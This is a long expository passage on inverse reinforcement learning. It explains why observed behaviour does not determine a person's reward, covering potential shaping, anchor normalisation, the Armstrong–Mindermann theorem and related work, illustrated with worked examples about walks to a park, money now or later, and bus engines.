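The recipe would be less of a worry if it were one source of ambiguity among many that further data might remove, or less of a help if other, stranger rewards also fitted the log. For softmax choice in a known environment, it accounts for everything. Rearranging the equations for Q and π gives

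r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − βE[V(s')]

Every reward that produces the policy π must satisfy this equation with its own V. Subtracting one such reward from another cancels log π and leaves Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s')], where Φ is the difference between the two V's. So any two rewards with the same softmax policy differ by potential-based shaping.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a slightly stronger result. For any choice of V, with one number for each state, exactly one reward both produces the observed policy and gives the states those values. The policy therefore carries no information about how good it is for the person to be in one state rather than another, which is why it could not help the friend with the offer of a lift to the park.

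Economists had reached their version of this result nearly twenty years earlier, when they were already using such models to simulate policies on education, retirement and fertility. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, list what the analyst has to fix in advance: the discount factor, the distribution of the private shocks, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference action. Exactly one set of utilities for the other actions then fits the data, but if the analyst fixes these inputs differently, another set fits equally well.

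*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general spaces of states and actions, where rewards can also take any value in situations that the person reaches with probability zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same family of rewards and then selects one by a least-squares criterion. The behaviour does not determine that choice, just as knowing that two numbers sum to 10 does not determine that both are 5.

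Omar gets his 3 for walking, but he might instead get it for arriving at the park. His behaviour on the old path would be the same, since every walk there ends at the park. On the rerouted path, if he were rewarded for arriving, he would get nothing for walking and would stay at home, as Ruth does. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which introduced this use of potentials in 1999, attaches the additions to moves from one state to another. These are the only additions guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. An analyst who records a reward for each state and action has averaged over the old destinations, and the average is wrong once the destinations change. Recording rewards by destination doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst can't tell from the log of the old path whether Omar likes walking or arriving.

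### Counting the unknowns

The earlier rough count, for a driver with ten states and three actions in each, compared the 20 free numbers in her policy with 30 rewards. The full model also has a discount factor and 270 free transition probabilities. Each of the 30 state-action pairs can lead to ten next states, and because their probabilities sum to one, only nine are free. That makes 301 unknowns.

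If her beliefs match the true chances, the analyst can fill most of the gap from the log, which records where her actions led. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. Magnac and Thesmar adopt a form of it and describe it as quite strong, since it implies that people know in advance about shocks to the whole economy, such as a recession. If the analyst makes this assumption but she is wrong about how often the motorway jams, the analyst will attribute her error to her preferences.

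Sometimes the analyst can fix the reward and infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, whose reward is plausibly 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the analyst can infer from the direction of players' serves how they think each serve affects their chances of winning.

The discount factor is harder to obtain. Magnac and Thesmar repeat a result by the economist Charles Manski that any model of a forward-looking person is observationally equivalent to a model of someone who ignores the future altogether (β = 0) and has different tastes. Ruth's neighbour could suppose that Ruth never thinks beyond the present moment and slightly prefers walking to sitting indoors.

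If the analyst knows both the discount factor and the transition probabilities, there are still thirty unknowns and only twenty observed numbers. Cao and colleagues point out that the missing ten are the potentials, one for each state. In Ruth's case there are three rewards, one observed probability and two potentials. Neither a longer log nor a finer description of the driver's situation helps, since each new state adds a potential. A third of the reward is always missing when each state has three actions, and half is missing when each has two.

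One of the ten does no harm. If Φ is the same number c in every state, the recipe adds (1 − β)c to every reward, which leaves all comparisons unchanged, but only if the person collects the addition in every period. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that constant shifts are innocuous only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose the model stops counting rewards when the driver gets to work. Adding 2 to the reward for each stretch of road would then favour the route with the most stretches, and a large enough addition would make driving in circles more rewarding than arriving.

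The count also assumes that the log records everything about her situation that affects her choice. If her car struggles above fifty miles an hour and the log omits this, the analyst will infer that she dislikes motorways. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* lists beliefs and constraints among the things a learned reward can absorb when states are missing.

### A reward that always fits

Because V can be anything, it can be zero in every state. The formula for the reward then reduces to

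r(s, a) = log π(a|s)

This sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, which works as long as she takes every action at least occasionally. The exponentials of these rewards are her choice probabilities, which sum to one, so V, the logarithm of that sum, is indeed zero everywhere. Softmax choice then returns the policy the analyst started with.

Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. It assumes nothing about what the person wants, yet no other reward can fit her behaviour better. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that it is the true reward after the usual shaping transformation, with −V as the potential. For both Ruth and Omar, it gives −0.80 for staying at home, −0.60 for walking and 0 for the park.

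| | Ruth's reward | Omar's reward | Logarithm of their policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | 1 | 1 | −0.80 |
| Walking | 0 | 3 | −0.60 |
| Each period in the park | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of walking on the old path | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Chance of walking if the path leads home | 27% | 88% | 55% |

The bottom right entry follows from the reward itself. With this reward, V is zero in every environment, so no destination is ever more attractive than another. The reward predicts that the person will act exactly as before however the roads change, as if all her behaviour were habit.

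A good fit is therefore no evidence that an analyst has found the right reward. Testing on held-out trips doesn't help, because the rewards in all three columns of the table would predict any number of walks along the old path equally well. Only her behaviour under different conditions could distinguish them, and only if we assume her tastes stayed the same.

Sophisticated methods have this problem too. Several early maximum-entropy methods assume that the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of its summed rewards. Cao and colleagues observe that, compared with the full model, this treats the value function V as constant, which means assuming that the person is short-sighted.

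Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, is more ambitious. It trains a program to imitate a person and, alongside it, a classifier that tries to tell the person's moves from the program's. The classifier gives each move a score f and calculates the probability that the move is the person's as

exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π is the program's current policy. The hope is that one part of f will turn out to be a reward that works in new environments. If training succeeds completely, the program behaves just like the person and the classifier can do no better than one half. This happens when exp(f) equals π(a|s), so f is log π(a|s). As Kang stresses, the method has then recovered the person's choice probabilities and nothing more. Getting from there to a reward takes separate restrictions, for example that the reward depends only on the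 state.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove, though, that log π gives the correct difference in value between any two policies as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. On the old path, Ruth's own reward gives 3 for always walking and 2 for always staying at home, while log π gives −0.60 and −1.60, so the difference is 1 in both cases. On the rerouted path, Ruth's reward gives 0 for always walking and 2 for always staying, but log π gives −1.20 and −1.60, so walking wrongly appears better under log π.

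They also show that the analyst can predict what the driver will do when an option disappears. If a landslide closes the coast road, all the rewards that fit her old log give the same prediction of how she will divide her trips between the motorway and the back streets. This holds if the landslide only removes an option. If the displaced traffic jams the motorway, her remaining actions have different consequences, and the rewards that fit the old log can again give different predictions.

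### People who always take the best action

A person who follows softmax choice reveals more about her reward than one who always chooses the best action. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that perfect choices show which action has the highest value, but not how much higher its value is than the others'.

Suppose the neighbour already knows that Ruth gets a reward of 1 for staying at home and 0 for walking. If she follows softmax choice and walks 55 percent of the time, the reward for the park must be exactly 3. If she always chooses the best option and always walks, the reward for the park could be anything from 2 upwards.

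Without that prior knowledge, even a reward of zero for everything fits. If nothing matters to Ruth, every policy is equally good, so whatever she does is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly, but the definition of an optimal policy allows them. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and because of it they preferred rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Under softmax choice, by contrast, a zero reward would mean that Ruth takes each of her three roads on a third of mornings, which doesn't match her log.

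But the additional information comes from the assumed shape of the randomness, which the analyst can't confirm from the log. Suppose someone chooses A over B 73 percent of the time and C over D 99.9 percent of the time. With Gumbel shocks, the preference for C is about 6.9 times as strong as the preference for A. With normally distributed shocks, it is about 5.0 times as strong. Both accounts reproduce the percentages exactly. Fixing the reward of one action in each state, or watching the person in a second environment, can remove the freedom that comes from potentials, but the recovered strengths will still depend on which shocks the analyst assumed.

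## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from rationality

All of these results assume that the person plans well and that the analyst knows how she plans, but neither may be true in practice. Ruth may walk to the park because she enjoys being there, because she has forgotten how noisy it is, or out of habit. An analyst who treats every action as a good way of getting what the person wants will mistake forgetfulness or habit for preference. If someone keeps putting off the dentist, for example, the analyst might conclude that she likes toothache.

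Rawat and Rust point out that the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess and Go, so people evidently don't optimise perfectly even when the goal is clear. Yet Rawat and Rust know of relatively little research on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on whether such people fail to optimise because they can't work out the best action or because they hold false beliefs.

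### Unlimited data and computing power

Better data and faster computers may not remove the difficulty. In 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explored this with a thought experiment he called the easy goal inference problem. Suppose we have a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. We could look up what Ruth would do if the path flooded, or if a friend lied to her about the weather. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants, and Christiano thinks even this version of the problem is wide open.

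Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the table already predicts Ruth perfectly. A machine that copies the table will do exactly what she would do, including her mistakes. To do better than Ruth, the machine needs an account of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and predictive accuracy can't be used to choose between accounts that all reproduce the same table. Christiano therefore regards the model of mistakes as the main part of the problem, and doubts that it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

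Commonly used models of human mistakes, such as softmax choice, are very simple. Christiano accepts that they are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. In his view, human decisions come from a messy mix of processes shaped by evolution. The most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values.

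Christiano gave no proof, so people might simply not have searched hard enough for a solution. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that part of the difficulty would remain however hard people searched.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their analyst, like Christiano's, has perfect knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy π. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume the person always takes the same action in a given state. Let p(R) be the policy that a planner p produces from a reward R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π, and the analyst has to find the right pair among the compatible ones.

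Their first theorem is that every reward belongs to some compatible pair. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Suppose somebody claims that Ruth hates parks more than anything. This claim fits her behaviour perfectly if it is paired with a planner that sends her to the park regardless of what she wants. The planner is silly, but nothing in the table of her behaviour rules it out.

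The theorem also works in the other direction. If the analyst fixes a planner that can produce the behaviour, some reward will lead it to do so. A perfectly rational planner can produce any policy, because a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else makes that policy optimal. Any behaviour, even if it is self-destructive, is therefore consistent with perfect rationality.

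Probability doesn't avoid the problem. To judge how well a reward R explains the behaviour, a statistician would compute

P(π | R) = sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where P(p) is how likely planner p was before anyone saw the behaviour. Without P(p) the sum has no value. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a case of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward as the "ought".

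### How much a machine could lose

It might still be possible to act safely without knowing the reward. The usual measure is regret, which is the total reward a machine could have obtained for the person minus the total it did obtain. In Ruth's case, with her discount factor of 0.5, walking to the park at once is worth 3 and staying at home for ever is worth 2. Every other plan falls in between. Suppose a machine that decides for her follows a plan worth v. If her true reward is R, the machine's regret is

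3 − v

Now suppose that her true reward is −R, so that everything she seemed to like is bad for her. Staying at home for ever is now best, at −2, and the machine's plan is worth −v. Its regret is

−2 − (−v) = v − 2

The two regrets add up to 1 whatever v is, so the larger is at least a half. A machine that tosses a coin to choose between walking and staying has a regret of exactly a half in both cases, and no plan has a better worst case.

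The general proof pairs each reward with its inversion in the same way. It comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who study a robot whose reward signal may be wrong in any way. For instance, a high reading in the shower might be faulty, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reading for cakes might be the faulty one. Everitt and colleagues prove that whatever the robot does, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any behaviour could incur. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to people by treating behaviour as a corrupted signal of the reward.

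*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reaches the same figure of one half for any rich enough set of possible rewards. In its simplest case, the world has two states, and either might be the only one with any value. The machine can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value.

The bound applies only to the worst case, and it assumes that every reward is possible. Someone who thinks that Ruth is a million times more likely to enjoy the park than to hate it can expect to do much better on her behalf. But modest restrictions on the possible rewards may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues construct examples in which at most two states have false readings. In these examples, a machine that weighs the possibilities by probability can still end up with nearly the worst possible regret, because it cannot tell from its observations which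 states those are.

### Three degenerate explanations of one walk

When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here. They start from three explanations that are compatible with any behaviour, which they call degenerate. The table lists these for the case where Ruth always walks to the park, along with the sensible explanation and its exact opposite.

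| Explanation | Reward for staying at home, walking, and each period in the park | Planner | What a machine that maximised this reward would do for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1, 0, 3 | Looks ahead and picks the highest total | Take her to the park |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | Walks to the park whatever the reward | Anything at all |
| Greedy | 0, 1, 1 | Picks the highest immediate reward | Have her walk to the park |
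| Anti-greedy | 0, −1, −1 | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Keep her at home |
| Sign-flipped | −1, 0, −3 | Looks ahead and picks the lowest total | Keep her at home |

Under the indifferent explanation, Ruth wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Under the greedy one, she wants only to do whatever she does. Like the reward log π, the greedy reward fails when circumstances change. If the council reroutes the path back to her house, a machine that maximises the greedy reward will keep her walking in circles. The anti-greedy explanation negates both the greedy planner and its reward, so Ruth dislikes everything she does and always picks what she dislikes most.

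### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of something. Their argument needs only six basic operations. One applies a planner to a reward to get a policy. Two others start from a policy and build either the planner that always produces it or the reward that gives 1 for following it. Another two form a planner-reward pair, either by adding a zero reward to a planner or by adding the greedy planner to a reward. The last negates both the planner and the reward in a pair.

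These operations can turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Turning the sensible pair into the indifferent pair takes three steps: applying Ruth's planner to her reward to get her policy, building a planner that always produces that policy, and attaching a zero reward. The greedy pair also takes three steps, and the anti-greedy pair takes four. Each step is a short piece of code, so a degenerate pair can never be much longer than the shortest compatible pair.

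Suppose the shortest program for any compatible pair has a million bits and the extra steps need at most 500. All three degenerate pairs then have programs of at most 1,000,500 bits. The sensible pair's program might be 500 bits shorter than that, or much longer.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the argument needs a condition on the language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of Ruth is the single character 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the language to be c-reasonable, which means that turning a compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or flipping its signs, never adds more than c to its length. In a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are at most c longer than the shortest compatible pair.

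The sign-flipped pair is a separate difficulty. The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Flipping the signs again restores the original pair, so the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c. However complex Ruth's true reward is, another explanation of about the same length fits the same behaviour, and under it everything good for her is bad.

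Explanations of about the same length can still differ greatly in probability. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits, trivial in a program of a million, makes the shorter explanation 1,024 times as likely. The proofs limit the difference in length but don't show which pair is shorter, so someone who takes these weights literally might still find that they favour the sensible pair over its opposite. But a difference of a few bits could easily come from the choice of programming language. "Pick the largest" and "pick the smallest" are about equally long in most languages, and it would be odd to judge whether Ruth likes the park by a small difference between them.

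### A conjecture about the sensible explanation

The argument so far is a theorem for any reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that ordinary languages are reasonable for a small c, but this seems safe, since each operation takes a line or two of code. They also claim that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest one, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. This is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments. It would be hard to prove, because a proof would need a formal definition of a sensible explanation, and finding one would come close to solving the whole problem.

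Part of their case is that a sensible explanation needs a lot of detail. It has to specify how far people fall short in every situation, such as how strongly an arbitrary number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate explanations contain none of this. Ruth never falls short under the indifferent and greedy explanations, and she falls short in the same way at every step under the anti-greedy one.

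They also argue that judging someone's rationality involves choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. A psychologist found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another experiment, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. So an explanation that one person finds sensible reflects that person's culture and history as well as Ruth's behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for extracting people's values and haven't found one.

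Critics have disputed each of these points. The sensible explanation is complex, but so is human behaviour, and the explanation's complexity counts against it only if a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. If Ruth's brain really works by wanting things and planning how to get them, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain her real planner and her real reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because one would have to build them from that program.

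Extra information doesn't always make something longer to write down. The law of gravity contains more information than a list of planetary positions over a century, because it can also be used to compute the next century's positions, yet it is far shorter. Physicists haven't finished their long search either, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

Physicists split the history of the world into laws and starting conditions. One could instead write down a degenerate law that lists every event in order and needs no starting conditions. If the existence of such degenerate splits discredits simplicity as a guide to human values, it would seem to discredit it for physics too.

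One difference is that physicists can try new starting conditions, such as dropping a different weight from a different height, to see whether the law still holds. We can't test a planner this way, because we would have to give Ruth new values while leaving her way of thinking unchanged. We see only the behaviour that one planner produces from one reward. Physicists also care mostly about predicting events, and any compatible pair will do for prediction.

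The critics seem right that the conjecture has weak support. It might be false if wanting and planning are separate parts of the mind. But if mental processes are as tangled as Christiano describes, the shortest program for human behaviour might have no parts that correspond to a planner and a reward. Even if the conjecture is false, the sign-flipped pair still fits the same behaviour, and its complexity would differ from that of the true pair by only a few bits.

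### Other ways of weighing explanations

These results depend on how one measures simplicity, and another measure could count running time as well as length. The greedy explanation looks slow, because its program has to run Ruth's policy once for each action open to her to find the one with a reward of 1. But the indifferent planner takes hardly longer to run than her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch how to make the greedy and anti-greedy explanations fast, if the planner can inspect the program that computes the reward.

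Judging the complexity of the planner and the reward separately helps little. An analyst who wants the simplest reward will choose the indifferent explanation, where the reward is zero, while one who wants the simplest planner will choose the greedy or anti-greedy explanation. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three. But the analyst could then treat Ruth as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends, and adjust the mixture until it meets the requirement. If the sensible pair meets it, so does the sign-flipped pair, since a minus sign hardly changes the complexity of either part. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most proposals of this kind are motivated by a wish to avoid their result, with no principled reason to expect planners and rewards to be equally complex.

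A more promising idea is that people share a planner and differ in what they want. If Ruth walks to the park and her brother stays at home in the same circumstances, no single planner that ignores rewards can account for both of them, which rules out the indifferent explanation. The greedy explanation still works, because the same greedy planner fits them both if each has a reward for doing what they do. The sign-flipped explanation also still works, because a shared planner that minimises reward fits them both if each person's reward is reversed.

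Another approach is to assume that people share a reward but differ in their planners. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines a mild version, in which several experts pursue the same reward with different, unknown discount factors. In its main tests, a search over discount factors in steps of 0.01 found a reward that fitted all the experts only when the factors were the true ones. But with two experts in a small test environment, some reward fitted both experts for every pair of discount factors, and about 40 percent of those rewards did badly on new tasks. Combining several people's behaviour can therefore help a great deal, but here it helped because the analyst already knew everything about each expert's planner except the discount factor.

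### Why more environments do not settle it

When the analyst knows the planner, a change of environment is one of the best sources of information. Ruth and Omar, for example, behave identically until the council reroutes the path. Rawat and Rust report that Cao and colleagues proved an analyst can determine someone's reward up to a constant by observing them in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities.

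This no longer works when the planner is unknown. The two environments can be combined into one large environment, with a label on each state to show which version of the path is in force. Ruth's behaviour in both is then a single policy in the large environment, so the theorem still applies. If she walks on the old path and stays at home when the path is rerouted, an indifferent planner can produce exactly that behaviour. Adding more environments, even every possible one, makes the policy cover more states, but the theorem applies to that policy too.

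An analyst could require the reward for walking to be the same under both labels. This excludes the greedy explanation, which requires that reward to be 1 on the old path and 0 on the new one. The indifferent and sign-flipped explanations still fit. If Ruth's true reward is the same everywhere, so is its negative, and a planner that minimises the total of this negated reward will match her behaviour in every environment.

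Most people find that watching someone in new situations reveals what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. Only four tens would beat her. If she calls, she may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the four tens. It would help to see what she does when she knows Bob's cards. If she then calls only when she is ahead, we would say she wants the money.

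When we infer from Alice's card play that she wants to win, we assume that she tries to get what she wants when she knows how. She would play every hand the same way if she wanted to lose but reliably did the opposite of what would make her lose. Nobody takes this second explanation seriously, but her play gives us no reason to reject it.

### Normative assumptions

People routinely judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, most of us assume that a man who hits his thumb with a hammer didn't want to, and that a promise made drunk counts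 for less than one made sober.

Advertising shows how much can depend on such an assumption. Suppose someone buys a drink after seeing a manipulative advertisement. She may be acting rationally on a taste the advertisement gave her, or the advertisement may have overridden her judgement without changing her tastes. Both accounts predict the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine overrides a person's reward when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour causes her high regret. This definition is workable, but applying it requires first deciding what her reward is.

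Because there is no natural default, the definition also counts a machine as overriding an irrational person if it leaves her alone when it could have made her more rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a robot that best served such a person's preferences would take control away from her. Their formalism doesn't yet include anything like a right to make one's own mistakes.

One hope is that a small set of normative assumptions, together with enough data, would be enough to infer the rest. These assumptions might come from the ones people already use to work out what others want, but those are no easier to identify than values. If a neighbour uses some rule to work out what Ruth wants, an analyst would have to infer that rule from the neighbour's behaviour, and the neighbour makes mistakes too. If he thinks that Ruth loves the park but would change his mind on reflection, the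 analyst needs to know what counts as reflection.

A rule for interpreting people would still be useful because an analyst could apply it to both Ruth and Omar, whereas knowing Ruth's values is little help in working out Omar's. The analyst might also use evidence other than behaviour, such as how the brain computes a decision. But where people's judgements of rationality differ, as they did between the Americans and the Indians, there may be no shared rule, and somebody will have to choose whose assumptions to use.

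### Ten now or fifteen tomorrow

A single choice about money shows which parts of this problem data can solve. Suppose Tom takes $10 now over $15 tomorrow, and each dollar is worth 1 to him when he receives it. He may discount steadily by a factor of 0.6 a day, so that tomorrow's $15 is worth 0.6 × 15 = 9 to him today. Or he may have a present bias of 0.6, which means he values any delayed reward at 0.6 times its immediate value, however long the delay. Tomorrow's $15 is again worth 9. Both explanations also work with any other factor below two thirds, because the $15 is then worth less to him than the $10.

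An analyst can separate the two explanations by moving both payments a month into the future.

| Offer | Steady discount factor of 0.6 | Present bias of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 now or $15 tomorrow | 10 against 9: takes the $10 | 10 against 9: takes the $10 |
| $10 in 30 days or $15 in 31 days | Still 10 to 9 in proportion: takes the $10 | 6 against 9: waits for the $15 |

Under steady discounting, the extra thirty days reduce the value of both payments by the same proportion, so the person's preference between them stays the same. A present-biased person would instead choose the larger payment, since neither is now immediate. Most people would reject steady discounting at this rate without the experiment, because it would make a million dollars in 30 days worth about 22 cents today. That judgement also relies on knowing something about people in general.

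Suppose that Tom waits for the $15 in the second offer, and the analyst rightly concludes that he has a present bias. That bias could still lie in either his planner or his reward. A dollar may be worth the same to him whenever it arrives, while his planner wrongly undervalues anything that isn't immediate. Or having something now may matter more to him at the time, and his planner may choose perfectly according to what he wants at that moment. Both accounts predict the same choice for every possible offer. But a machine acting for Tom should wait for tomorrow's $15 in the first offer if the bias is a mistake, and take the $10 if it is part of what he values.

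Letting Tom commit himself in advance might not settle the matter. Suppose that next month he will choose between $10 at once and $15 a day later, and that he can sign an agreement today that commits him to the $15. If he foresees that he would otherwise take the $10, he will sign, which would show that he knows about his bias and that today he wants to restrain it. But when the day comes, he might pay a dollar to get out of the agreement. The analyst would then know what Tom wants at each date, but not which of his wishes a machine should serve.

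Skalse and Abate illustrate the same conflict with a gym membership. Joining costs 1, a workout costs 16, and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, giving full weight to the present step, half to the next and a third to the one after. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. After joining, she values the rest of the plan at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she skips the workout. Only a constant discount rate rules out such reversals. Skalse and Abate point out that for people who discount in any other way, there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

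Most people would say that the gym member really wants to exercise and that going home is a lapse. The numbers could be exactly the same for a parent who plans every morning to work late but goes home to the children every evening, yet many people would say that this parent really wants to go home.

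## Choosing assumptions that single out one reward

Suppose an analyst settles on a planner, for example by assuming that Ruth follows softmax choice and discounts at a constant rate. Many rewards still fit her walks to the park, because her behaviour doesn't determine the shaping potential of any state. Economists and engineers have several ways to fix these potentials. Each requires a further assumption about the person, and the data can test only some of these assumptions.

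### Anchor actions

The standard method in econometrics uses the reference action, or anchor action, from Magnac and Thesmar's result. The analyst treats its reward as known in each state, usually as zero, and Kang shows in three steps how to compute all the other rewards. Here a₀ is the anchor action in state s, and σ = 1.

The first step is the earlier formula for differences in Q, with the anchor as one of the two actions:

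Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀) = log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)

So once the analyst has the anchor's Q, all the others in that state follow.

The second step finds V. By the softmax formula, Q(s, a₀) equals V(s) + log π(a₀|s). Because the anchor's own reward is zero, Q(s, a₀) also equals βE[V(s')], where s' is the state the anchor leads to. Putting the two together gives

V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + βE[V(s')]

Each state gives one such equation, and V is the only unknown. Because β is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. The first term is large when the person rarely takes the anchor, which suggests that the state offers much better options.

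The third step works back to the rewards. V gives the anchor's Q, the first step gives the other Qs, and subtracting the discounted future leaves

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − βE[V(s')]

For Ruth, we can take staying at home and sitting in the park as the anchors, each with a reward of zero. Sitting is all she can do in the park, so its probability is 1 and the logarithm of that probability is 0. That gives V(park) = 0.5 × V(park), so V(park) is zero. She stays at home 45 percent of the time, and the negative logarithm of 0.45 is 0.80, so V(home) = 0.80 + 0.5 × V(home), which gives V(home) = 1.60. Staying then has a Q of 0.80, and walking has a Q that is 0.20 higher, or 1. Walking leads to the park, where V is zero, so the reward for walking is 1.

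These rewards reproduce her behaviour exactly. But if the council reroutes the path to lead back home, the rewards predict that she will walk 73 percent of the time, when she will actually walk 27 percent. By setting both anchors to zero, the analyst assumed that Ruth is as happy at home as in the park, which left her liking for walking as the only explanation for her walks.

With the true anchors, 1 and 3, the same steps give the correct reward of 0 for walking. With anchors of 0 and 2, every reward comes out 1 too low, but all the predictions are still right. So shifting both anchors by the same amount does no harm here, but getting the difference between them wrong does, and Ruth's behaviour on the old path contains no information about that difference.

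### The dispute over normalisation

Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", arguing that it fixes the location of the reward without limiting which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do after a change.

Kang is right about the fit, and nobody could refute the choice of anchors with a log from a single environment. But the anchors in the example exclude Ruth's actual preferences, because they give zero reward both for staying at home and for sitting in the park, and Ruth values the two differently. Adding a constant to every reward would keep those two equal, so it wouldn't make them match hers.

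A normalisation is harmless if it changes the numbers but not the predictions, as switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius does. The anchor assumption is not harmless in this sense. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the reward can be determined from its average in each state under any reference policy, and an anchor is a special case of this. Another common choice is to assume that the rewards in each state average zero over all the actions. For Ruth, this gives −1/3 for staying, 1/3 for walking and 0 for the park, and the predicted chance that she walks the rerouted path is 66 percent. The anchor assumption leads to a different percentage, so the two assumptions cannot both be harmless.

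Van der Laan and colleagues also suggest that the average could come from separate data with recorded rewards. A firm might have such data for profit or fuel. Nobody has records of how much Ruth enjoys the park, so for human values the analyst usually has to choose the anchor by judgement. The analyst can at least try several plausible anchors and report which predictions change.

### Bus engines

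Some anchors are easier to defend than others. In Rust's 1987 study, a bus depot manager looks at each engine's mileage and decides whether to keep or replace it. Kang describes replacement as the anchor and the cost of a new engine as part of the model's specification. Van der Laan and colleagues instead list the replacement cost among the quantities economists estimate.

The two descriptions are compatible. Suppose a new engine costs the same whatever the mileage on the old one, though the analyst doesn't know how much. If two rewards have this property and fit the log, they can differ only by a potential that is the same at every mileage, which shifts all the rewards by one constant. Setting the running cost of a brand-new engine to zero fixes that constant, and the analyst can then estimate the replacement cost in units of σ.

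The important assumption is that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage. This is plausible because the supplier charges the same for a new engine however worn the old one is. But if mechanics take longer to remove a worn engine, the assumption is wrong, and the error will end up in the estimated running costs. The manager's replacement decisions won't reveal the error, though the depot's labour records might.

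### Leaving a story as an anchor

*Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) applies an anchor to a much larger problem. It analyses 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform that publishes fiction in episodes. At each episode, a reader can leave the series or continue, perhaps by paying or waiting. To separate how much readers enjoy an episode from how much they look forward to later ones, the researchers used a form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, with neural networks that take the text of the episodes as input.

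As Rawat and Rust explain, the anchor is leaving. It has a reward of zero and leads to a state where nothing further happens, also worth zero. This makes the arithmetic very simple. Leaving has a Q of zero at every episode, so

V(s) = −log(probability of leaving at s)

Suppose 5 percent of readers leave at episode ten, and β = 0.9. Episode ten then has a V of 3.00. If 20 percent leave at episode eleven, its V is 1.61, and the reward for reading episode ten is log 0.95 + 3.00 − 0.9 × 1.61, or about 1.5. If only 2 percent leave at episode eleven, its V is 3.91, and the reward for reading episode ten is about −0.6. In both cases 95 percent of readers carry on, but in the second they read a weak episode to reach a better one.

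The study found two main groups of readers, those who pay and those who wait. Together they did most of the reading and made nearly all of the purchases. The study's simulations suggest that free access can increase a reader's later purchases. Free access helps readers who are willing to pay a lot get through the weaker episodes, so the platform would do better to charge for the most engaging ones.

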